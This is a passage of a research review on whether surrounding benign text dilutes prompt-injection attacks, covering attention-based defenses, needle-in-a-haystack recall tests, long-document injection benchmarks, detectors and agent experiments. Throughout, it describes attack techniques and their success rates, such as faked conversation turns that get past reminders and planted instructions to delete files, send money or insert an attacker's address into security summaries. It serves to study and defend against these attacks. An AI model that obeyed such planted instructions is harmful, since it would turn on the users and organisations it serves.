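*PISanitizer* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the attention that injected text attracts to defend long documents. Before a document reaches the main model, a smaller model receives it with a request to follow any instructions it contains. The smaller model generates a single token, and the software checks how much attention that token gives to each part of the document. For each document token, it averages the attention weights over the heads in each layer and keeps the highest layer average. Then it smooths the results, groups nearby peaks and deletes the strongest group if it exceeds a threshold. It repeats this up to five times and passes the cleaned document to the main model.

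The researchers tested the method on six kinds of task from LongBench, a benchmark with prompts of about 4,000 to 20,000 tokens, and put the attack at a random place in the document. Without a defense, attacks with optimized wording succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B in 82 to 100% of cases, depending on the task. After cleaning, at most 2% succeeded. On average, the method found 90% of the attack's tokens, and 80% of the tokens it deleted belonged to the attack. It deleted less than one token on average from documents without an attack.

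Both sets of figures count against the idea that an instruction disappears among thousands of benign tokens. The undefended model usually obeyed the instruction, and the smaller model's attention usually showed where it was. But Geng and colleagues did not keep the attack the same while adding text, so they can't say whether it would have succeeded even more often in a short document.

The request to obey the document also makes the attack stand out more than it would in normal use. Without the request, the method still caught most attacks, but 10% of the simplest ones got through on one task, compared with about 4% when the request was included and 63% with no defense. The researchers suggest that the model may not pay enough attention to the injected instruction without the request. The result is some evidence that attention to an attack depends on the task.

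Adaptive attackers could try to write an instruction that works without drawing attention. Geng and colleagues tried six such attacks, including one optimized only to lower the attention the instruction receives. It succeeded in 62% of cases without the defense and 4% with it. The researchers argue that wording that makes a model obey also tends to attract attention. Their tests support this, but a stronger search might find wording that makes a model obey without attracting attention.

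### What attention weights show about causes

So far, the evidence from these heads is mostly correlational. A token's effect on a head's output is its weight multiplied by its value, so a large weight on a value near zero has almost no effect. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) studies the first token of a text, which often receives a large weight. In one experiment, that token's value was close to zero, and setting it to exactly zero made little difference. Replacing it with an ordinary value while keeping the weights the same sharply increased the model's error.

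Small weights can also be misleading, which matters more for dilution. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews 2019 work by Serrano and Smith, who found that removing tokens with high attention often changed little, while removing tokens with low attention sometimes caused complete failure. In *AttnTrace*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) found that only a few tokens in an influential text carry high weights, so the text's average weight can be low even when it determines the reply. They also found that weights spread out when several texts push the model towards the same output, so each text looks unimportant although together they determine the result.

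A signal that researchers can read reliably may not drive a model's behavior. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on a model's internal state to tell whether a sentence was an instruction or data. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.92 on their hardest test. They then changed the part of the state that carries this distinction and checked which tool the model chose. The change never altered the choice when made in the earlier layers they tested, but it did so in 82 to 98% of cases when made a few layers later.

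To learn whether attention causes obedience, researchers have to change the attention and see what the model does. *IterInject* (2026) tested this in Qwen3.5-27B on 28 successful attacks from AgentDojo. Blocking all attention to the injected text in a band of middle-to-late layers changed the outcome of 9 attacks. Blocking it in earlier layers changed 4 outcomes, and blocking it in the last layers changed 3. Subtracting 5 from the injected text's attention scores in the middle-to-late band, a milder intervention, changed 6.

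That milder version nearly simulates dilution. In the formula, subtracting 5 from Δ is equivalent to multiplying N by e^5, or about 148. So the equivalent of 148 times as much competing text in those layers stopped only about a fifth of the attacks. However, the other layers could still carry the instruction, and 28 cases is a small sample.

In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) changed attention throughout the model. For each head, they trained a few numbers that raise or lower its attention to untrusted text, such as tool results, and left the rest of the model unchanged. Against attacks written by a second model trained to write them, the highest success rate fell from 97% to 10% on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B and from 99% to 1% on Llama-3.3-70B. These drops show that attention is part of what makes the attacks work.

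They also tried turning down the attention to all untrusted text by the same factor in every head, which is nearer to what dilution would do. The results on AgentDojo were:

| Relative weight of untrusted text divided by | Attack success rate | User's task completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| about 4 | 11.1% | 60.8% |
| about 10 | 1.5% | 50.8% |
| about 28 | under 0.4% | 22.6% |

Thin attention can stop attacks, but the agent also loses information it needs for its work. The separately trained heads avoided most of this loss, with 1.1% attack success and 59.6% of tasks completed. Filling an inbox with benign email can't target particular heads in this way. Even in the uniform version, Shilov and colleagues left the user's instruction at full strength, whereas added email takes weight from that instruction too. Dilution would therefore probably protect less than the table suggests.

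Some of the attention that a model pays to an attack may be useful, because a model that pays little attention to a malicious email is also less likely to report it. The training reduced attention to untrusted text in most heads but increased it in a minority. When Shilov and colleagues kept only the increases, GPT-OSS-20B warned the user about planted instructions in 28% of emails, up from 11% in the unmodified model, and followed them slightly less often.

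## What needle-in-a-haystack tests show

Researchers can also use a model's answers, rather than its attention weights, to tell whether it overlooks things in a long text. Since 2023 they have used needle-in-a-haystack tests, in which a model has to find one fact planted in the text. If models often miss the fact, they might also miss a malicious email among many harmless ones.

### How the test works

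*Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) describes a typical needle-in-a-haystack test. The researchers placed the needle, a sentence giving a secret passphrase of five random characters, between 10% and 90% of the way through text from old books. The prompt ended by asking for the passphrase. Each trial used a new passphrase, so the models could not know it from their training. When the models had to write an answer, the texts were 1,024 to 4,096 tokens long, and an answer counted as correct only if it contained exactly the right characters. The researchers left enough room that truncation never removed the question.

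Companies run the same test on much longer texts. The *SAGE Celer 2.6 Technical Card* (2026) describes a test with 15 needle positions at each length, from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, and three runs per setting. Researchers usually plot the results as a colored grid, with text length on one axis and the needle's depth on the other. They call the share of correct answers recall.

If the needle stays at the same relative depth, short and long trials differ only in the amount of benign text. This is close to the experiment needed to measure dilution, but the planted item is harmless and the model succeeds by using it.

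### From one needle to eight

*Lost in the Middle* (Nelson Liu and colleagues, 2023), an early and influential study, tested models on questions accompanied by 10, 20 or 30 documents. Only one document contained the answer, and its position varied. With 20 documents, GPT-3.5-Turbo was right 75.8% of the time when that document came first, 63.2% when it came last and 53.8% when it came tenth. With no documents at all, the model was right 56.1% of the time, slightly more often than when the answer was in the tenth document.

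In November 2023 the developer Greg Kamradt published the test that made the method popular. He inserted a sentence about the best thing to do in San Francisco into Paul Graham essays and asked GPT-4 Turbo about it, varying the text across 15 lengths and the sentence across 15 positions. The model's recall began to fall above about 73,000 tokens, mainly when the sentence was between 7% and 50% of the way through the text.

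Anthropic's Claude 2.1 scored 27% on the same kind of test. In *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1* (2023), Anthropic raised this to 98% by starting the model's reply with a phrase that introduced the most relevant sentence in the text. Anthropic attributed the low score to the model's reluctance to answer from a single sentence that looked out of place. The model could find the needle even without the added phrase, so the 27% doesn't measure how often it overlooked the needle.

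Later tests were harder. *RULER* (Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) has 13 tasks, including finding several needles, following a chain of references, and counting. GPT-4 scored 96.6% at 4,000 tokens and 81.2% at 128,000. All the models tested were advertised as handling at least 32,000 tokens, but only about half performed acceptably at that length.

*NoLiMa* (Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) removed the words that the question and the needle have in common. The needle might be a sentence about Yuki living next to the Semper Opera House, and the question might be which character has been to Dresden, so the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99.3% in short texts to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, and 11 of 13 models fell below half their short-text scores.

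*Context Rot*, a July 2025 report from the search database company Chroma, tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, and found that they became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks. Chroma also added distractors, sentences that resemble the needle but don't answer the question. One distractor lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. As with search and attention, text that resembles the target interferes with finding it more than unrelated text does.

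### Where recall stands

The *Sabiá-4 Technical Report* (2026) calls the simple test saturated, meaning it no longer separates good models from bad ones, with most current models scoring above 98%. The report uses a harder test instead, called multi-round co-reference resolution (MRCR). In OpenAI's version, the text is a long conversation in which a user repeatedly asks for similar pieces of writing. With eight needles, eight of the requests are identical, and the model must reproduce the reply to one of them, such as the third. The score depends on how closely its answer matches the original reply.

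The March scores below come from *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), and the later ones come from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. All the scores are from tests with eight needles.

| Model | Scores published | Length in tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | March 2026 | 1 million | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 512,000 to 1 million | 36.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 1 million | 76% |
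| Gemini 3.6 Flash | July 2026 | 1 million | 54.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | September 2026 | 512,000 to 1 million | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 512,000 to 1 million | 96.3% |

Comparisons between companies are unreliable. Google, for example, uses its own version of MRCR. *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025) found that developers had used several versions of both MRCR and the simple needle test, so their published results weren't comparable. The three OpenAI models are easier to compare with each other, and their scores rose from 36.6% to 96.3% in about six months.

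Recall is even better at shorter lengths. Between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5% and GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. An inbox of 200 emails of 300 tokens each is only 60,000 tokens. At that size, a model as good as GPT-6 Astra is unlikely to miss an email just because there are many others.

Models still have trouble with other tasks on long texts. In November 2026 the research institute Ai2 released *StateBench*, which tests whether models can track facts that change over a long document and shows where they do poorly. But an attack doesn't depend on that skill, because the model only has to detect one instruction.

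### A needle that nobody asked for

In a needle test, the question specifies what the model should find and often repeats some of the needle's words. In an attack, the user doesn't ask for the attacker's instruction, so a worker who wants the date of a meeting gives the model no reason to look closely at an email about forwarding the sales forecast. The *NoLiMa* results suggest that shared wording matters, since GPT-4o lost about 30 points at 32,000 tokens when the question and needle had no words in common. High scores on ordinary needle tests may therefore exaggerate how often a model picks up an attack, and benign text may dilute attacks more than those scores suggest. Needle tests and attacks differ less when the worker asks for a summary of the whole inbox, because then every email is relevant.

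It also shrinks for knowledge poisoning. If someone asks for a supplier's bank account, a planted false statement answers the question directly. A model with good recall will find it, along with any true statement on the same subject.

An injected instruction can be easier to notice than a needle. It may address the model directly, claim to be urgent or tell the model to ignore everything else, and some attention heads react strongly to such text even in long inputs. The *SAGE Celer 2.6 Technical Card* warns that contrived insertions can distort needle tests. One likely distortion is that a model finds the needle because it looks out of place. This is a flaw in a recall test, but the same effect may help an attacker, whose instruction also looks out of place in a work inbox.

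Using MRCR scores to estimate how many attacks a model misses can also overstate the protection, because the test requires the model to tell eight almost identical requests apart and count them correctly, whereas an attack needs no counting. When GPT-5.4 scored 36.6%, it may well have noticed all eight passages and reproduced the wrong one, so its score doesn't mean that it would overlook nearly two thirds of the emails in a very long archive.

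In some injection tests, attacks were more dangerous in the middle of the text than at the beginning, so GPT-3.5-Turbo's poor performance in the middle doesn't mean that an attack there is harmless.

The largest difference is that a needle test measures whether a model finds the planted text, while an attack also requires the model to obey it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an experiment that helps separate the two. An agent had a browsing task but no internet access, though it could reach a simulated message board where planted messages encouraged it to disclose private information or approve illicit access, among other things. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra both found the board in at least 97.5% of trials. Sol interacted with it in 84% of trials and followed its instructions in 52%. Astra interacted with it in 27% and never followed its instructions.

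OpenAI designed this test to provoke bad behavior and revised it several times, so 52% is not a normal rate. The board was also easy to find, and the experiment did not vary the amount of harmless text around it. The two models found the board about equally often, so finding it doesn't explain why they behaved differently. Astra's lower rate of interaction explains only part of the gap. When the models interacted with the board, Sol followed the instructions about 62% of the time (52 divided by 84), and Astra never did.

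High recall therefore doesn't guarantee that an attack will succeed. When a model scores low on recall, an attack may still have failed for some reason other than the model overlooking it. Claude 2.1, for example, found a needle but tended not to use it.

### Instructions on real web pages

Most injection tests use attacks that researchers wrote. Khodayari and colleagues also tested instructions they had found on real websites. They sampled 100 distinct instructions and asked 13 models to summarize the pages that contained them. Each model got every page in four forms: plain text, HTML (the code of the page), a snapshot of the rendered page, and the raw server response, including its technical headers. The researchers checked all 5,200 runs by hand.

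Very few of the instructions worked. The last column below leaves out the runs in which the model produced no usable output:

| Form of the page | Instruction followed | No usable output | Followed, among usable outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% | 3.9% |
| Snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% | 1.4% |
| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% | 0.3% |

HTML and raw responses are much longer than plain text, and the instructions in them worked less often. Many of the long pages exceeded a model's context window, so the model failed before it could either summarize the page or obey the instruction. Khodayari and colleagues therefore warn against reading the low rates as resistance, even though they look like an effect of dilution.

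Failed runs don't explain the whole difference, however. Leaving them out raises the rate for HTML only from 1.1% to 1.4%. This correction may be too small, because small models failed most often on long inputs and were also the most likely to follow the instruction. But even if 8% of the failed runs would otherwise have followed it, which was the rate for small models on plain text and the highest for any group, the totals would be about 2.7% for HTML and 2.3% for raw responses, still below the 3.9% for plain text.

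Khodayari and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to structure. HTML markup shows that an instruction is in a comment or hidden text, which is a reason to distrust it, while in plain text the instruction is mixed in with the rest of the page. The snapshots support this explanation over dilution, because they are much shorter than the HTML, yet the instructions succeeded equally rarely in both.

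Some of these runs may also have tested a model on an instruction it could not see. About half of all the instructions that the researchers had collected from the web were in response headers, which only the raw version includes, and a snapshot may leave out hidden parts of a page. If the sample included such instructions, the 3.9% for plain text may be lower than the rate at which models obey instructions they actually read.

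The 3.9% figure is also not a good estimate for a determined attacker. In the full collection, 99% of the instructions directly tried to override the model's task, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of cases. Many of the instructions came from site owners who have little reason to refine the wording until it works on a particular assistant.

Small models followed the planted instructions most often, in 4.2% of runs, compared with 1.2% for large open models and 0.6% for medium-sized and closed models. This suggests that overlooking text was not the main protection, because the small models had the most trouble with long inputs and would otherwise have been the safest. They also pointed out the planted instruction in only 4.8% of runs, compared with 25.1% for the closed models.

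These models were asked only to summarize a page, not to find a needle, yet they noticed the instruction in it in at least 25.1% of runs. The true share is probably higher, because a model can notice an instruction and ignore it without comment. In six cases, however, a model recognized the instruction as malicious and still complied, for example by switching to German.

### Better recall and better resistance

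If some attacks fail only because a model overlooks them, a model with better recall will overlook fewer of them, and the protection will disappear even if the attacker changes nothing. This is an argument against relying on the volume of benign text, similar to the warning that Evtimov and colleagues gave about weak web agents.

The recent scores support the first half of the argument, since models find much more in long texts than they did a year ago. Longer context windows also remove the crude protection seen in the web-page tests. Epoch AI, a research group, gives maximum windows of 1.05 million tokens for the GPT-5.6 models and 1 million for Claude models. With windows that large, many fewer web pages will cause a failure.

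Better recall doesn't necessarily make attacks more successful, because developers also train models to resist injections. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra against an automated attacker. Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injection attacks in OpenAI's internal tests, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test by the security company Gray Swan, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra, down from 27.0% for Sol.

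As a rough model, suppose an attack succeeds with probability r × c, where r is the chance that the model notices the malicious item and c is the chance that it then complies. An upgrade makes the attack more successful only if r rises by a larger factor than c falls. From Sol to Astra, recall on the longest texts rose from 73.8% to 96.3%, a factor of 1.3. The internal attack success rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of about 18, and the Gray Swan figure fell by a factor of about 3. If we used these figures for r and c, the gain in resistance would easily outweigh the gain in recall.

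They are poor substitutes, because MRCR doesn't measure whether a model notices an attack, and the injection tests already include some cases in which the model may have missed it. The upper limit on the effect is more robust, because recall can't exceed 100%. A model that already notices three quarters of malicious items can become at most a third more vulnerable through better recall alone. If a model notices 96%, missing the rest prevents only about 4% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. The capability argument is therefore most worrying for a company that upgrades from an old or small model. Recent models may have little of this protection left to lose at ordinary input lengths.

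Resistance has no such fixed limit, and it can improve or worsen. The Gray Swan attacks came from contests held earlier in 2026, before Astra's release, so they don't show how Astra would do against someone who kept adjusting an attack until it worked. Progress also varies between tests. Anthropic reported that its model Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan injection benchmark, but was broadly comparable to two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, across its tests of attacks on agents.

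To separate the two trends, a tester could put the same malicious email in inboxes of different sizes and run two sets of trials. The first set measures recall by having the user ask about something only the malicious email mentions. In the second, the user asks for an ordinary summary, and the tester records whether the model obeys the email, ignores it or warns about it. If recall and obedience both fall as the inbox grows, it is plausible that the model is overlooking the email. If obedience falls while recall stays near 100%, the model can still find the email, so the benign mail must be affecting what it does with the instruction.

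## What happens when the malicious instruction is read

Several groups have run experiments similar to the second half of that test. They put an attack into the context window, varied the amount of harmless text around it, and recorded whether the model obeyed. In most of these experiments the attack was certain to be in the window, so the failures can't be due to the attack never reaching the model.

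### Short passages and their long twins

In *MINE*, Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026) built matched pairs of short and long texts. They started with 900 short encyclopedia passages, each with a question that the passage answers. A language model picked out the sentence with the answer, then wrote 1,500 to 2,000 words on the same subject to go before that sentence and as many to go after it, without giving the answer away. The 694 long texts that passed all the checks averaged 4,032 words, or about 4,900 tokens, whereas earlier tests of this kind mostly used texts of 100 to 300 words. Both texts in a pair have the same question, so differences in question difficulty can't explain a change in the attack's success.

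The injected instructions were unrelated to the question. One told the model to write an advertisement for shoes. The researchers tested three open models with five fixed styles of attack, from a bare instruction to an invented conversation that leads up to the instruction. The table gives the average success rate of the attacks in the short texts and then in the long ones.

| Safeguard | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen3-30B |
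|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2 → 87.4% | 70.5 → 75.5% | 76.5 → 73.5% |
| Reminder not to follow instructions in the data | 89.8 → 85.5% | 43.1 → 81.4% | 70.5 → 71.4% |
| Warning about malicious content | 85.9 → 87.5% | 51.1 → 80.4% | 64.7 → 59.2% |
| Special marks around the data | 74.4 → 61.8% | 56.6 → 58.0% | 61.2 → 52.2% |
| User's task repeated after the data | 61.6 → 52.2% | 29.4 → 25.5% | 32.6 → 27.7% |

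Without a safeguard, using more than ten times as much text barely changed the attacks' average success rate. The rate would have fallen sharply if obedience depended on the attack's share of the text. As the text got longer, success fell in seven of the 15 combinations of model and attack, by at most 6.6 points, and rose in the other eight, by up to 15 points.

The added text made two of the models worse at the user's task. With an attack present and no safeguard, Llama-3.2-3B answered 23.1% of the questions correctly in short texts and 9.3% in long ones, and Llama-3.1-70B fell from 39.4% to 29.9%. Qwen3-30B improved slightly. For the two Llama models, the filler seems to have made the sentence the user needed harder to find without changing how well the attack worked.

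On Llama-3.1-70B, two of the safeguards stopped working in long texts. The reminder cut the attack's success rate by 27 percentage points in short texts, but in long texts the rate was about six points higher with the reminder than without it. The change was largest for an attack that fakes the start of a new conversation turn. This attack got past the reminder in 23% of short texts and 89% of long ones.

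Phan and colleagues conclude that long texts dilute such warnings. That may be right, but the evidence comes from one model. On Qwen3-30B, the reminder did little at either length, and the warning worked slightly better in long texts. On Llama-3.2-3B, neither helped much at any length, so there was little protection for long texts to dilute.

Repeating the user's task after the data held up better, probably because the repeated task always comes just before the reply, while a reminder in front of the data ends up thousands of words away from it. Special marks around the data also held up. With these two safeguards, the attack's success rate fell by 4 to 13 points in five of the six comparisons when filler was added, so filler may give a defended model a little extra protection. At least a quarter of the attacks still succeeded in each of those long-text tests.

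The defense that gives *MINE* its name keeps only the passages that are most relevant to the question and most similar to one another. This is a stricter version of the relevance filtering that search engines do by accident, and no fixed attack got past it more than 3.3% of the time on any of the three models. The researchers then wrote an attack for someone who knows exactly how the filter works and tested it on Llama-3.1-70B:

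| Safeguard | Short texts | Long texts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2% | 98.9% |
| Reminder | 61.1% | 98.3% |
| User's task repeated after the data | 16.3% | 39.8% |
| *MINE* | 4.8% | 23.2% |

So the simple safeguard that had held up best became much weaker in long texts once the attacker adapted, even though the attack targeted a different defense. *MINE* itself keeps 5 passages from a short text and 40 from a long one, which gives a disguised instruction more places to blend in and may explain part of *MINE*'s decline. The attack imitates the subject of the surrounding document, so it may have differed between the two lengths, and the table doesn't strictly measure dilution. It does suggest that a careful attacker has more to exploit in a long document.

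### Resistance that disappears on full papers

The documents in *LongPIBench* are closer to those used in office work. Liu and colleagues had models review a research paper, screen a résumé, review a code change, or summarize an email thread. The inputs ranged from thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. The attacker wanted a high score for the paper, a "qualified" verdict for the candidate, approval of the code, or a link in the email summary.

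For their length test they used the paper reviews. They kept the paper, the attack and the model the same, and gave the model either the abstract alone, the abstract with two random sections, or the full paper. They also reworded the task slightly so that it asked for a judgment on whatever sections were there. These are the attack's success rates for four of the seven conditions:

| Defense | Abstract | Abstract and two sections | Full paper |
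|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 93% | 98% |
| SecInfer | 92% | 93% | 91% |
| PromptLocate | 13% | 19% | 45% |
| MetaSecAlign 8B | 0% | 2% | 78% |

MetaSecAlign 8B is a version of Llama-3.1-8B with extra training to ignore injected instructions. If a detector raises an alarm, PromptLocate finds the injected passage and deletes it. SecInfer uses extra computation while the model is answering.

The last column is doubtful because all seven of its figures, including the three left out here, are identical to averages over all four tasks that appear elsewhere in the same paper. Someone may have copied the averages into the wrong row. For paper review alone, the paper reports 100% for MetaSecAlign and 56% for PromptLocate. Those figures would make the increase steeper, so the increase itself seems real, but 78% is probably not the right number for full papers. A small part of the increase also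 doesn't come from obeying the malicious instruction, since MetaSecAlign gave 15% of full papers a high score when there was no attack.

The results have other inconsistencies. With no defense, the attack succeeds on email summaries 70% of the time in one comparison and 97% in another, apparently for the same model and attack. The length test is worth repeating.

On three earlier benchmarks with short inputs, SecInfer, PromptLocate and MetaSecAlign each let through at most 1% of attacks. On *LongPIBench*, they let through an average of 91%, 45% and 78%, and Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to length. Length can't be the main reason for SecInfer, because it failed 92% of the time when the input was only an abstract. The attack is a request for a better score, written as if it came from the conference's organizers, and SecInfer may be bad at stopping that kind of request. MetaSecAlign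 resisted the same attack in the abstract, so the added text is a much better explanation for that model.

It is unclear why the paper's length would affect a model trained to resist injected instructions. Added text can draw attention away from a warning in the prompt, but it can't weaken trained resistance in the same way, because that resistance is part of the model's weights. MetaSecAlign may rely on the markers that separate the user's instruction from the untrusted text, which are thousands of tokens away from an attack deep inside a paper. Or its training examples may have been mostly short. Both are guesses. Liu and colleagues write that choosing between explanations would require studying the model's attention or internal representations.

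The attack's position could also be involved. In a separate test without defenses, moving the attack from the front to the end raised its success rate from 53% to 87% in code review, from 62% to 70% in email summaries and from 92% to 100% in paper reviews. But the test doesn't show how sensitive MetaSecAlign is to position.

The attacks in these documents also worked on newer models, despite the thousands of tokens of ordinary text around the malicious instruction. The 61% success rate against GPT-5.6 mentioned earlier was an average over these four tasks, compared with 8% when there was no attack. For Qwen3.5-9B, the rate was 98% with the attack and 10% without it.

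### Detectors and the length of the text

Many systems run a detector on incoming text before the main model reads it. Liu and colleagues tried nine detectors on their long documents. On the email threads, five of them performed as follows:

| Detector | Clean threads flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 43% | 21% |
| DataSentinel | 77% | 14% |
| PIShield | 0% | 85% |
| Prompt Guard | 1% | 98% |
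| Prompt Guard 2 | 95% | 0% |

The other four flagged either every thread or none. Attention Tracker, Hung and colleagues' method, separated attacks from harmless inputs almost perfectly in their own tests.

One possible fix is to cut long documents into pieces. The researchers ran the detectors on segments of various sizes and counted a document as malicious if a detector flagged any segment. For most detectors, larger segments led to more missed attacks and fewer false alarms. In this case, surrounding the same instruction with more benign text did make it harder to detect.

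Smaller segments caught more attacks but produced many more false alarms, partly because splitting a document into more segments gives the detector more chances to err. If a detector wrongly flags 2% of clean segments and its errors are independent, the probability that it flags at least one segment in a clean 50-segment document is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%.

Length doesn't harm every detector, however. In a master's thesis, *LLM based prompt injection detection accuracy*, Prudnikovas (2025) asked five language models whether a text contained an injection. The thesis used more than 1,000 injections, surrounded by up to 50,000 tokens of other content. Accuracy rose for every model with the first 1,000 tokens of HTML and then varied without a clear pattern, although Prudnikovas had expected it to fall steadily as the text grew. The best model, GPT-4.1, reached 98.8% accuracy.

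Abdelnabi and colleagues ran a similar check for false alarms. They had used fairly short examples to set their detectors to flag fewer than 5% of clean texts. They then ran the detectors on 1,000 emails from the Enron archive, which are much longer and full of ordinary requests such as "please send the report". Individual detectors falsely flagged between 0% and 5.7% of the emails. So a detector can keep false alarms low on longer text, but a good result on short inputs doesn't guarantee that it will.

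### Two emails or ten

The contest that Abdelnabi and colleagues ran is the test most like the worker's inbox. Against GPT-4o-mini, teams did worst on the level with only two emails. The researchers measured this by the team success rate, the share of teams trying a level that solved it. They preferred this to counting submissions because a team might submit hundreds of failed attempts on one level and then reuse what it had learned on the next.

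The number of attempts supports the same conclusion. In the contest's first phase, teams that beat the text classifier first failed an average of 157 times on the two-email level and 49 times on the level with ten recent emails. When a language model acted as the detector, the averages were 677 and 225. These averages are rough. For the text classifier, the standard deviation on the two-email level was 669 attempts, so a few very persistent teams could account for much of the difference.

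Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o-mini's safety training may work less well in longer contexts. OpenAI trained the model on an "instruction hierarchy", to give the developer's and the user's instructions priority over any in the data. If that training works less well as emails accumulate, the contest results and the MetaSecAlign result have a similar cause.

But the contest wasn't a controlled comparison, because the position of the attacker's email changed along with the number of emails. Position probably doesn't explain the result, though. In most tests an attack at the end does at least as well as one in the middle, but here the attack at the end of two emails did worse than the one in the middle of ten.

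A more serious problem is that the teams learned as they went. One successful team wrote that attacks that worked on two emails often worked on ten without changes. If most teams began with the first level, they did their trial and error there and reached the ten-email level with a finished attack. The larger inbox would then look easier to attack even if the number of emails made no difference. To avoid this problem when comparing defenses, the researchers averaged the attempts over all levels.

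Even so, that team's remark counts against a strong dilution effect. Its attack email appeared alongside one other email at first and nine later on, and the attack often still worked.

One combination, Microsoft's Phi-3 model with a defense called spotlighting, did become harder to attack when there were more emails. Spotlighting replaces the spaces between words in the emails with a random string so that the model can tell data from instructions. Attacks on Phi-3 with spotlighting almost never succeeded on the levels with ten emails. On the level with two, spotlighting seemed to protect Phi-3 less than it protected GPT-4o-mini.

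Abdelnabi and colleagues suspect that Phi-3 couldn't properly process so much oddly formatted text. That would accidentally protect against the attacker's email, but it would also prevent the assistant from reading the worker's other emails. The researchers consider GPT-4o-mini a more realistic test of spotlighting because it could still perform the assistant's task.

### Agents that have read the attack

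In *Where You Inject Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that work with coding projects, office applications and other tools. They planted the same instruction in different places and counted a trial only if the agent had retrieved the planted text. Their success rates therefore measure the last two factors of the chain, attention and compliance.

One analysis compared the lengths of 15 files in the coding projects with how often GPT-5.4 obeyed an instruction planted in each. Spearman's ρ, which compares two rankings, would be −1 if the attack always worked less often in a longer file and 1 if it always worked more often. It was −0.34 (p = 0.22), a weak link that could easily be due to chance.

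With only 15 files, this result can't rule out an effect of length. A 95% confidence interval for ρ runs from roughly −0.7 to 0.2, so the effect could be fairly strongly protective or slightly harmful. The files also differed in kind, and nobody lengthened any of them to test the effect.

The kind of file mattered. GPT-5.4 followed the instruction about 2.6 times as often in a README or TODO file, where people normally write instructions, as in a code or data file. When the instruction was to list all the files on the system, the attack succeeded 86% of the time in the README and 30% in data files. An attacker who can choose the file would gain much more from that choice than from changing the file's length.

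Guo and colleagues also tested whether the amount an agent has read before it reaches the attack affects the attack's success. They took one office task with four sources of information, had GPT-5.4 read them in all 24 possible orders, and ran 1,440 trials. The attack succeeded in 6.8% of cases when its source came first, and in 3.5%, 5.4% and 4.9% when it came second, third and fourth. The confidence intervals overlap, so the results give little support to Rashidi's idea that a late instruction looks out of place to an agent, though success rates this low leave little room for a decline.

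Their best evidence for protection comes from longer tasks. They sorted coding tasks by the number of separate jobs each one contained:

| Jobs in the task | Attack success among trials where the agent read it | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.8% | 20.7–27.2% |
| 2–3 | 12.2% | 10.5–14.1% |
| 4–5 | 10.7% | 9.3–12.1% |

Giving the agent two or three jobs instead of one halved the attack's success rate, and the intervals are far apart. This could be real dilution, since an agent with more legitimate work to do may pass over an instruction unrelated to any of it. In another of the paper's tests, GPT-5.4 silently ignored the instruction in two thirds of the failed attacks and explicitly refused in one third, which at least fits this explanation.

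Simpler differences between the groups could also explain the result. The groups contain different tasks, and the combined tasks began with an added request to look around the project first. The mix of files also changes, because each combined project has only one README and one TODO file, where attacks worked best, while every extra job adds only code and data files. If the average attack success rate gives each file equal weight, it would fall even if each file were as dangerous as before. The small difference between the last two groups also suggests that adding more work soon stops helping.

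The strongest models in this study hardly ever followed the malicious instruction. GPT-5.6 did so in at most 0.6% of trials in any of the three environments, and Claude Opus 5 in at most 2.6%. GPT-5.6's rate on *LongPIBench* was much higher, at 61%, but the attacks there asked for very different things. Many of the instructions planted in this study were plainly harmful, such as deleting system files or sending money to a stranger, while *LongPIBench* asks for a good review or an approval, which models routinely give.

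The wording was also fixed. When Guo and colleagues trained a model to write attacks, one version succeeded against GPT-5.4 in 33.3% of trials, while three standard attacks in the same places never succeeded. The surroundings were the same, and all the agents had read the planted text.

### Security logs: a test in which volume worked

The clearest case of filler stopping an attack is in Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel*. The project tested an assistant that summarizes network logs for a company's security team. An attacker can write to such logs just by visiting the company's website, because each visit leaves a record that includes text from the visitor's software. The planted text was meant to get the attacker's email address into the summary as the contact for reporting the problem.

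The researchers used five small open models and archives of 10, 50 and 100 logs. They planted either one malicious log, one malicious log disguised as the kind of security event the analyst had asked about, or several copies. Each cell in the table below averages 250 runs. For the larger archives, the table also shows whether the search passed the malicious text to the model, where the researchers reported this.

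| Logs | One malicious log | One disguised log | Several copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60.4% | 55.6% | 13.6% |
| 50 | 0.0% (always retrieved) | 0.0% (never retrieved) | 14.0% |
| 100 | 0.0% (never retrieved) | 0.0% (always retrieved) | 1.2% (always retrieved) |

In two of the four cases where the attack success rate was zero, the model never encountered the malicious instruction, but in the other two it did. With a single malicious log, the success rate fell from 60.4% to zero when the total number of logs rose from 10 to 50, even though the search returned the malicious log every time. With 10 logs, Qwen 2.5 7B had followed the instruction in every run.

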